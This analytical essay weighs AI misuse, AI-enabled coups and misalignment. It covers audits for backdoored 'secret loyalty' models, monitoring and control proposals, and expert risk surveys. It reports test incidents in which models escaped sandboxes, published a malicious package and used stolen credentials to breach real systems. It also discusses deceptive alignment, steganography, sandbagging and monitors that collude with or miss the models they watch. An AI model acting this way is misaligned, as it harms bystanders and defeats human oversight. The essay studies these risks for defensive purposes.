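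O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Before using an agent in a powerful government job, officials would have to show that it reliably follows the law. Developers wouldn't have to translate every statute into computer code, since language models can already reason about ordinary legal texts. One attraction is that companies would not have to choose moral values for everyone, because in a democracy elected representatives write the laws and independent courts interpret them.

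However, someone can take over a country without breaking the law at every step. A head of state may be able to change the law first, and inserting a secret loyalty into a model might not be illegal. In Mali, a law-following model might have refused to help without the court orders that the customer wanted to avoid. But it would do much less to protect a Chinese dissident whom the police monitor under official policy.

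The law is also least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most, because the president, the legislature and the courts may each accuse the others of acting illegally. Davidson suggests that an AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries instead that AI might enforce the law too well. American independence, for example, was illegal under British law. A country that automates its army has to decide in advance whose side the army would take in such a conflict.

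O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI that breaks the law, and they acknowledge that present training methods can't guarantee that an AI agent will obey the law. A government that dislikes one supplier's limits on using its AI can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

### Looking for secret loyalties

An agent that appears to follow the law may be waiting for orders from someone else. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could detect such a loyalty. They trained open-weight models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared about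 70 percent of the time. It almost never appeared in conversations about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models without looking inside them, including asking about the loyalty directly and writing the start of the model's answer for it. None worked when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew which politician the model served, the highest success rate was 17 percent, and many combinations of method and model still found nothing. An automated auditing agent also failed to tell the altered models from normal ones when it wasn't told the politician. Even when it was told both the politician and the trigger, its scores did not consistently separate the altered medium-sized model from the normal version, although people who read the transcripts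 could see a difference.

Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read random samples and picked out planted conversations even when they were a small share of the data, though less accurately as that share fell.

The models were fairly small and their loyalty was crude, so the results don't show how an expert audit team with full access would do on a leading company's model. But they are a good reason for doubt when auditors who can only chat with a model report that it has no secret loyalty. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its history. Even this access has limits, because an executive who plants a loyalty may be able to alter the records. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could also compromise the system that monitors the model.

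Kwon and colleagues are more optimistic in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Unlike a model with unknown goals, a secretly loyal model favours a particular person or group, so auditors can check whether it treats anyone unusually well. Kwon and colleagues note that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developers may not have intended this as a loyalty, but auditors could look for this kind of pattern.

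### Shared control and openness

Governments can also try to prevent any one person from controlling enough AI to take over. Forethought recommends that large groups of military robots act only on orders approved by several officials, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could operate a robot while a rival company's AI could shut it down. These safeguards could slow an army in battle. They also protect less than they seem to if every supplier uses the same company's AI to design its products, or if the president can dismiss any official who withholds approval.

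If AI companies were more open about their internal work, it would help outsiders notice a plot. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought wants companies to reveal what these models can do, who is using them and with how much computing power. Employees, outside auditors and legislators from all major parties would still see any details too sensitive to publish. This would make it harder for an executive to divert thousands of chips to a private project.

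This depends on accurate information. A secretly loyal model could deliberately fail a test of its abilities, and executives could falsify the usage records. If the plotter is the head of state, some of the officials who receive the reports may be part of the plot. Forethought also recommends strong protection for whistleblowers, but whistleblowers can protect the public only while people still do the work.

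Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these checks. It still expects the checks to help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing several checks also takes time and may warn everyone else.

### How many people should have access

Sharing powerful AI can make a coup harder and terrorism easier. A simple model illustrates the conflict. Suppose *k* people or organisations have a dangerous capability, and each has a chance *p* of using it for a catastrophic attack. There is also a chance *q* that a sole holder would use it to seize power, and this chance falls as others gain the means to resist. The total risk is roughly

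risk = 1 − (1 − p)^k + q/k

If p is 0.1 percent and q is 10 percent, both invented for illustration, the results are:

| Number of holders | Risk of an attack | Risk of a seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | about 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | about 2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | about 10% |

One holder is about as dangerous as a hundred, but for a different reason. When p is small, the safest number of holders is close to √(q/p), which is 10 here. That number would fall to about three if each holder were ten times as likely to attack, and rise to 100 if each were a hundredth as likely.

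The best number of holders therefore depends on the capability. Instructions for making a pandemic virus could be catastrophic in the wrong hands but are little help in governing a country, so few should have them. Advice on political strategy would help a terrorist much less and a would-be dictator much more. Forethought makes similar distinctions and would usually share strategic abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and keep military abilities from the public while several government bodies oversee them. A capability that nobody is supposed to have needs very strong safeguards, because the first person to get around them would be its only holder.

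The model simplifies by treating a coup and a terrorist attack as equally harmful and by assuming that all holders are alike and act independently. But ten agencies that obey the same president may amount to one holder, and a holder with much weaker AI may be unable to restrain anyone. The model also ignores safeguards. A customer whose requests a company filters and records is less dangerous than someone with an unrestricted copy of the AI. The number of holders also changes over time as dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread.

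Who controls access also matters, because anyone who can remove other people's access can become the only one who has it. Anthropic decided which organisations got early access through Project Glasswing, and a government order later led it to withdraw two newer models from everyone. Sharing access would protect a country better if courts, opposition legislators and competing companies had access that no president or chief executive could withdraw alone.

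## Whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk

Researchers disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk, partly because they count the cases differently. Misuse of AI for weapons, cyberattacks or coups begins with a person who wants something harmful, but a misaligned AI could cause harm that nobody intended. Sharing AI among courts, companies and rival officials protects a country only if each of them can control the AI it holds. If the systems pursue aims that nobody gave them, each additional holder is another place where a system could escape control.

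### The case for misuse

A model can help someone commit a crime long before it could overpower humanity by itself. The person supplies whatever the AI lacks, such as money, a laboratory or a reason to try again after a failure. An AI that sought power for itself would have to get all of this without anyone stopping it.

Some people are also already willing to use AI for harm. The misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 included cyberattacks, weapons projects, surveillance, influence operations and fraud. Nobody has a comparable list of AI systems that set out to gain power for themselves.

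Holden Karnofsky took this side in his 2011 emails to Jaan Tallinn, and Simon Friederich expected the danger from misuse to outlast the danger from misalignment.

This case is weakest on scale, because frequent misuse by spies and fraudsters is compatible with a low risk of catastrophic misuse.

### The case for misalignment

Even after a terrorist attack that killed millions, the survivors would probably still have governments and laboratories to respond with. A misaligned AI that outmatched all of humanity could threaten everyone at once, including its builders.

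A misaligned AI would ruin the plans of anyone who hoped to use it to take power. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this point in a reply to David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" means existential risk. If someone tries to become a dictator but can't align the AI, Bensinger wrote, what they wanted no longer matters, and the outcome looks much like any other loss of control. He considered the risk of global totalitarianism "small but non-negligible" if researchers solve alignment, and thought that lesser abuses by overconfident developers were a larger risk.

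A simple model shows how much depends on whether alignment succeeds. Imagine AI that is powerful enough to take over a country. Let *a* be the chance that it obeys whoever directs it, *h* the chance that somebody uses obedient AI to take over, and *m* the chance that disobedient AI takes over by itself. Then

risk of human takeover = a × h

risk of AI takeover = (1 − a) × m

If *h* is 10 percent and *m* is 50 percent, both invented for illustration, the two risks are equal when *a* is about 83 percent. AI takeover is more likely if *a* is lower, and human takeover is more likely if it is higher. Two people who disagree only about how hard alignment is could therefore rank the risks differently. Better alignment also shifts risk from AI takeover to human takeover, the dilemma Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. The model leaves out pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, which don't require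 AI this powerful.

### Comparable dangers, or exaggerated ones

Tom Davidson considers AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. Either could begin with people giving AI systems more and more important work, including in the armed forces, until the systems are in a position to seize power. The systems might then do so for a goal they acquired in training or for a person who planted a secret loyalty. Some precautions, such as auditing models for hidden aims and stopping insiders from tampering with training, help in both cases, so the case for them depends little on which danger is larger.

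There are reasons to suspect that both dangers are exaggerated, though few writers argue this outright. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably put the chance of disaster at 10 percent, and that estimate could stay high only because nobody can find out enough to lower it.

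This criticism applies most strongly to misalignment. Researchers can at least test some of the steps towards a biological weapon, and when Active Site did so, novices with AI did much worse than almost everyone had forecast. But risks that are hard to analyse can also turn out to be larger than people thought, so Garfinkel's observation gives more reason to distrust the estimates than to lower them.

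### What the published estimates separate

The best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe don't separate misuse from other causes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several of them. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, gave a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going very wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

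The same is true of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

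Two smaller surveys do separate the causes. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers invited to take the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* responded. They had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI, one was a war made worse by AI, and one was "intentional misuse of AI by one or more actors" outside such a war.

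The median for each listed scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" received 20 percent. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50 percent in total. Misalignment ranked well above misuse, but partly because it had three entries on the list. If the organisers had listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and coups separately, misuse might have received a larger total. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario received 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. The survey prompted Samuel Martin's report on war.

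The more recent survey covers a shorter period and less extreme harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The averages for the most relevant risks were:

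| Risk | If nobody takes new measures | If governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank first, but narrowly. The 95 percent interval for their estimate runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The experts also rated only the areas they knew, so different people rated each risk. A fourth category, AI with dangerous capabilities, scored 21.5 percent, but it covers harm from both misuse and misalignment.

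The 21 percent covers catastrophes that could kill no one, such as a series of cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion, so it is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. Some experts on the panel thought AI with current designs was unlikely to pursue its own goals, while others thought this might be unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic.

Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though an event had to kill about 800 million people to count. No tournament seems to have published separate figures for misuse and misalignment. The nearest equivalent is the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected for a very large human-caused outbreak, but these forecasts cover only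 biology and include laboratory accidents.

Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and added one about the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI received 88 percent of the answers, and malicious use received about 0 percent. This is very weak evidence about the world, because the models probably repeat what people have written. The question was also about extinction and permanent disempowerment, which are easier to imagine an AI system causing than a terrorist causing.

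Together, the two expert surveys fit the view that misuse is more likely to cause a catastrophe in the next few years, while misalignment accounts for more of the risk of an irreversible one. But both surveys rest on opinion, and the 2020 survey predates the AI systems discussed in today's debate.

### How bad each would be

The less likely danger can be the larger one if it would kill far more people. If catastrophic misuse had a 10 percent chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 1 million. If misaligned AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million. Misuse would be the larger danger by this measure only if the chance of extinction from misalignment were below about 1 in 8,000.

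Takeovers are harder to compare, because many people might survive either kind. Davidson's Forethought paper *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* compares a world ruled by AI with one ruled by a person or small group who used AI to take it over. Davidson leans towards thinking human rule would be worse.

He starts by comparing the values of ordinary people and ordinary AI systems. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. Developers can also monitor AI far more closely than society monitors people. He thinks today's models are kinder and more honest than most humans.

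The training of an AI system that seizes power must have gone badly wrong, but Davidson argues that developers might fail to make an AI accept human control and still succeed in giving it fairly good values. A person who takes over the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely of AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would probably be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might make.

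He also gives reasons for doubt. People know much less about the values of future AI than about human values, so the worst AI systems could be worse than the worst people. Developers are likely to train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with less emphasis on kindness. A human ruler might behave better once nobody threatened their position.

Replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong challenge several of these steps. One commenter argues that AI is much more likely than a human dictator to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that if people survive under a dictator, their descendants may someday be free. Another answers that every dictator so far has needed other people, as Hitler needed his inner circle, but that a ruler with obedient machines might need nobody and could replace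 most of humanity with AI companions.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expects developers to rely increasingly on training that rewards results, which he thinks is likely to make alignment harder. In his view, this would make AI takeover more likely and worsen the values of any AI that took over.

The point about extinction is the best reason to consider AI takeover worse on average. It affects how the two risks rank, though human takeover is still not a minor danger. In the model above, the expected harm from the two is equal when alignment has an 83 percent chance of success. If human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, that figure would rise to 98 percent.

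Stopping a coup could do more harm than good if the coup would have ended the race to build AI and so prevented an AI takeover ten times as bad. One answer is that plotters would have few human helpers to check their AI, so a coup would give misaligned AI a very good opportunity to keep power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotters anyway, alignment was probably going well, and without the coup there would most likely have been no takeover at all.

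### Cases that fit both descriptions

Whether misuse or misalignment ranks as the larger risk depends on how we classify cases that involve both. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) gives an example in which a businessman named Bob can buy an AI system to plan his company's strategy. His company needs the system to thrive rather than struggle. Bob suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many 21st-century businesses thriving, and nothing else of value remains.

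This outcome matched the AI systems' goals, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly accepted it in exchange for a better business, so Grace thinks it also resembles misuse. It may even have been an accident by the legislators who left the choice to him. Grace concludes that the disaster required both a selfish person and a misaligned AI.

If misuse means deliberately directing AI to cause serious harm, Bob is not a misuser, because he wanted profits and only tolerated the harm. That definition is clear, but it classifies a great deal of human wrongdoing as misalignment. If three of ten imagined catastrophes involve only misuse, three involve only misalignment and four involve both, misuse accounts for either 30 or 70 percent of them, depending on whether the mixed cases count as misuse.

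The categories in Kauk's study have the same problem. "Malicious use" included people who deliberately release uncontrolled AI agents. But the study listed the theft of AI systems by malicious actors as an example of organisational failure, and automated warfare as an example of competitive pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the existing ways of sorting such risks fairly subjective.

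Krueger objects to dividing the dangers into accidents and misuse. He thinks most existential risk from AI is *structural*, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident makes it seem unforeseeable and excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm.

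Some researchers defended the division in their replies. Steven Byrnes wanted a simple way to distinguish AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from AI that does so because they wanted it to. He found that newcomers tended to think he meant the second even after he had repeatedly explained that he meant the first. Rohin Shah, who was later lead author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, thought that people can call something an "accident" and still blame someone for it, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

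Krueger is right that the two words leave out a developer who sees a danger and releases the system anyway. Vetting customers would not stop that developer. Byrnes's distinction is still useful, because a developer who wants a safe system may fix a fault that a malicious one would exploit. Richard Ngo goes further than Krueger, proposing in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

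### Intrusions that nobody intended

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models gaining access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made contact with two of them and that neither had noticed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

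In all four cases, the testers had asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

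Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from several points in the test with clearer signs that the target was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It called both faults misalignment, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

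Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute, affecting real people and organisations. A configuration mistake can't explain these results, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

These incidents are good evidence against the assumption that AI does what its users mean, but much weaker evidence that AI seeks power for itself. The testers had asked for an attack, the usual safeguards were off, and the models went too far in carrying out the task. A system that goes too far in a task may stop when the task ends, while a system that seeks power has a reason to continue.

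The same fault could also make misuse worse. An attacker may not care whether an AI agent harms bystanders, so a reckless agent could do more damage than the attacker planned. But the agent could attract attention and expose the attacker sooner.

The incidents also weaken Davidson's argument that developers can monitor AI closely. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Other safeguards would have caught it, including the classifiers on the publicly released Fable 5.

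### What would change the ranking

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it will be to align more capable models. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. If this rate kept falling in stronger models, including outside simulations, the case that misalignment is the larger risk would weaken. That case would become much stronger if a model hid a goal from its developers across unrelated tasks, or resisted correction when its assigned task gave it no reason to. Good test results are less informative than bad ones, because a model skilled at deception would also pass.

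The comparison also depends on how long AI can help people carry out mass attacks before it could take over by itself. A longer gap gives misuse more time to cause a catastrophe first. If the risk of catastrophic misuse were 1 percent a year, the total risk would be about 5 percent over a five-year gap and 18 percent over a twenty-year gap. Signs that AI was close to running laboratories, factories and its own research without people would suggest a short gap.

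Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would provide the most useful evidence about terrorism. A high completion rate would strengthen the case that misuse is the nearer danger, and another low rate would weaken it, but neither result would tell us much about misuse by states or the risk of a coup. The risk of a coup depends more on whether armies deploy machines that obey one leader without legal limits, and on whether auditors learn to find secret loyalties.

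The view that both dangers are exaggerated would gain support if models as strong as today's best circulated freely for several years without making mass attacks more common, and if AI agents with broad permissions rarely exceeded their instructions. A near miss from either misuse or misalignment would be strong evidence against that view.

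## Research and policy if misuse were the only risk

Suppose evidence showed that AI systems pursue only the aims that developers or users give them. Misuse would then be the remaining danger, and governments and AI companies would have to decide which research to keep funding and which rules to rewrite. Developers could still train models to refuse harmful requests, because refusing is an aim that a developer gives them.

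### Research that would lose its point

Research into whether AI systems have hidden aims of their own would be the first to end. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a long chapter on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, including whether training could have given them dangerous goals. In March 2026, METR published an outside review of a similar assessment for Claude Opus 4.6. If models couldn't acquire such goals, the people who do this research could move to other work.

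If misuse were the only risk, much of the research would still be needed, because it tests what a model *can* do rather than what it is inclined to do. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI began studying whether its models can hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. A criminal could order an obedient agent to do all four. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI systems that could commit disastrous sabotage if somebody directed them to, "either deliberately or inadvertently". Only the inadvertent cases would drop out if misuse were the only risk.

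If misuse were the only risk, research on getting models to follow their operators' intentions more precisely would become ordinary product development, and it might make misuse easier. Making refusals permanent would be much more appealing than it is now, because any goals a model defended would be ones its developer meant to give it. The main remaining worry would be that the developer had chosen bad goals.

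### Research that would continue or grow

Developers would still need models that reliably refuse harmful requests, and auditors would still need ways to find loyalties that somebody had planted in a model. Monitoring would matter just as much. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A dishonest employee might exploit similar vulnerabilities.

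Monitoring would also become easier. In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak explains that if AI systems don't share an agenda of their own, a developer can have one model check another and add more checks until few failures get through. For example, if each monitor independently catches 70 percent of harmful actions, three of them catch about 97 percent (1 − 0.3^3), but they may catch none if they are all secretly cooperating with the model they watch. Barak thinks today's models mostly fail in ways related to the task they were given, so such checking already works to some extent. If misuse were the only risk, it would work fully, except where an insider had given the monitors the same loyalty as the model they watch.

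If misuse were the only risk, research on people would gain the most, because the largest unknowns would be who attempts an attack and how much AI helps them. Better uplift trials, which measure that help, would be an obvious use of funding. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 5 to 10 percent in the share of novices who complete the core laboratory tasks. Identity checks, DNA screening and vaccine research would also have a stronger claim on funding.

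If misuse were the only risk, the protection of model weights wouldn't change much in practice. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, notes that keeping weights safe from theft and tampering generally helps against both misuse and misalignment.

### Ngo's case for a single agenda

Richard Ngo thinks the two lines of research are close enough that the distinction between them does little good. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a 2024 talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, he argued that people will increasingly misuse AI by telling an agent to go off and do something alone. From then on, events look much as they would if the agent had chosen the aim itself. He gave several technical parallels:

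- Watching what users ask for and watching what AI agents do require much of the same infrastructure.
- A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well until it sees a reason to switch to its own plan, and a *backdoored* model behaves well until it meets a trigger that somebody planted. Researchers looking for either are looking for inputs that radically change what the model does.
- AI systems might pass each other hidden messages, which is called steganography. The danger is that one system's message leads another to do something bad, and a person who jailbreaks a model, or talks it past its refusals, does the same thing.
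- A rogue AI gathering power resembles a small group of people gathering power.

Ngo proposed replacing both categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. Either the humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and it might not be known which. Ngo said the people trying to stop the coalition usually don't need to know.

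Company rules offer some support for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, explains that a model with strong biological abilities triggers safeguards against misuse, while one with strong hacking abilities probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment once OpenAI uses it widely internally. Hacking skills can help an AI system escape a network as well as help a criminal get into one.

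The parallels are closer for tools than for research questions, and several kinds of work address only misuse or only misalignment. A trial that measures how much novices gain from AI provides almost no evidence about what a model would do unprompted. Checking customers' identities does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Conversely, researchers who study how ordinary training can produce aims that nobody chose would have nothing to find if misuse were the only risk.

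Even tools that help against both misuse and misalignment can work differently for each. A planted loyalty benefits someone, so auditors can look for a person whom the model favours, but an aim that emerged by accident may benefit nobody. Monitoring can also deter people. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. The officer may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying could be fatal if the company might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. Nobody knows whether a misaligned model could be deterred in this way, or how.

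Once someone has caught the coalition, the right response also depends on whether a human or the model was in charge. Retraining the model doesn't help much if an executive planted its loyalty and can do so again, and arresting the executive doesn't help much if the model was pursuing its own plan. Ngo's category is useful for designing alarms, but investigators would soon need to distinguish misuse from misalignment again.

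### When the attacker is a state

Ngo's second argument, about policy, holds up better. Armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, but he pointed out that people usually discuss these weapons as a terrorist problem, in which someone publishes a model and a small group uses it to make a pathogen. A state that wants AI for making biological weapons will have it whether or not anyone publishes a model, so openness may mainly help the defenders. The threat of biological weapons can therefore be a reason to restrict open models or to release them, depending on whether one fears terrorists or states.

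This is right about the major powers but not about every state. Mali's surveillance platform runs on local computers, using a model that Anthropic can't switch off, and few poor countries could train a comparable model themselves. Open models also help defenders more against hacking than against disease.

Small attackers become more dangerous as AI spreads, and large attackers become more dangerous as it becomes concentrated. Barak describes a similar conflict between control and distribution, where a measure against one danger can worsen another. The table applies this to the three kinds of actor.

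| Actor | Best control | Control that backfires | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups | Safeguards on hosted models, backed by DNA screening and quick patching | Publishing a dangerous model's weights so that nobody can monopolise it | Laboratory trials with current models, and better data on how many people attempt attacks |
| States | Deterrence, agreements between rivals, and stronger defences at home | Limiting strong models to a few approved users, which leaves many defenders without them | How much time and staff AI saves expert teams, and whether it weakens nuclear deterrence |
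| Insiders who control AI | Shared control, outside audits and legal limits on what they can order AI to do | Moving the strongest models into one closely guarded project | Who uses the strongest models internally and for what, and whether auditors can find planted loyalties |

The guarded project shows the conflict most clearly. It would keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and make theft by a foreign state harder, but it would also give the project's head the exclusive access that a coup requires. Sharing the model with several institutions would reduce that danger but give thieves more places to steal it from.

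Barak favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. He also suggests making sure that well-intentioned people have far more computing power than attackers, so that their AI can anticipate an attacker's moves. This could work against terrorists, who will never own many data centres, but not against a government or company that owns most of the computing power.

To guard against insiders, he trusts oversight more than a model's good character. A model in a classified facility may have too little information about the outside world to recognise a power grab, and he doesn't want AI deciding when to leak secrets. He would give strong AI to the people who oversee the government, along with the press and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor could read more classified material than any human inspector, because its operators could erase its memory afterwards. If misuse were the only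 risk, this would be an attractive idea, since the monitor would have no agenda. It would still be difficult to choose who writes the monitor's instructions, because a president who wrote them could tell it to ignore the president's own conduct.

### What present rules cover

AI companies and governments have written their rules mostly to guard against outsiders who misuse a model and models that escape control. They give much less attention to the risk that insiders will seize power.

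Three documents show this, in addition to Anthropic's and Google's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

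| Rules | Misuse | Loss of control | Power seizure by insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons | One threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Part of its recommendations for AI that automates research |
| Google | Thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation | Thresholds for AI research ability and for stealth | No separate threshold |
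| OpenAI | Tiers for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks; manipulation still exploratory | Tiers for autonomy and deception, mostly exploratory | No category |
| European Commission | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation | One of four risks that developers must always assess | "Concentration of power" is an example to consider |
| State of California | Expert help with weapons of mass destruction | Evading the control of the developer or user | No category |

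California's law also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, whether the agent misbehaves or a criminal sends it off to work alone. Read literally, the law leaves out a cyberattack in which a hacker closely supervises the agent. That omission would be strange if misuse were the only risk, since a human directed every step of some of the most serious intrusions that Anthropic found.

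The law's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude many coups. It leaves out lawful activity by the federal government and covers only risks involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A bloodless takeover might cause neither. But some of the law's other requirements could help expose one. Large developers must publish and follow plans that cover how they secure unreleased weights against their own staff as well as outsiders. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI.

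Google's framework has a similar gap. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, Google requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, but not before using it internally. Its safeguards for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal use. A company that feared only misuse would need to extend its misuse safeguards in the same way, because insiders could misuse the model too.

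The European code comes closer, at least on security. It defines "insider threats" to include senior managers, disgruntled employees and a model that copies its own weights out of storage. Ngo would probably approve of grouping them together. But this part of the code deals with the theft and leaking of models, and a chief executive planning a coup may already have all the access they need.

Anthropic's written policy goes furthest in addressing misuse by insiders. In May 2025, its main security standard excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand. The July 2026 version of the policy recommends that once AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, developers make sure that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", can use the AI to cause a catastrophe. It suggests dividing up access and monitoring what employees do.

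This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other companies don't. It does plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve the company's risk reports, though its board and an independent trust also see them, and outside experts must review some. If misuse were the only risk, much of the effort that now goes into looking for misaligned models should go into strengthening this part of the policy.

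### The cost of preparing for the wrong danger

These changes would all be reasonable if misuse were the only risk, but some would be dangerous if models could also acquire their own aims. A developer that ruled this out might let AI monitors read every secret, use its strongest model to monitor other copies of that model, and make the model's goals almost impossible to change. If the model then did acquire its own aims, the monitors could cooperate with the systems they were watching, and the model's goals would be hard to correct. The developer might also have dismissed the researchers who could have noticed the problem. Barak expects that careful monitoring throughout training would reveal scheming before models became good at hiding it, but developers would have to keep looking for it.

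A government that made the opposite mistake and worried only about misalignment would leave society exposed to people who misuse AI. It might be satisfied once a single well-guarded project had built a perfectly obedient AI, which is roughly the situation at the start of the fictional Project Prometheus coup. It might also neglect DNA screening and the protection of hospitals. Even a moderate attack could then do lasting political damage. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack well short of a catastrophe, and a panicked American government stops all new models from reaching the public. Only the laboratories and the security services then have the best AI, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first.

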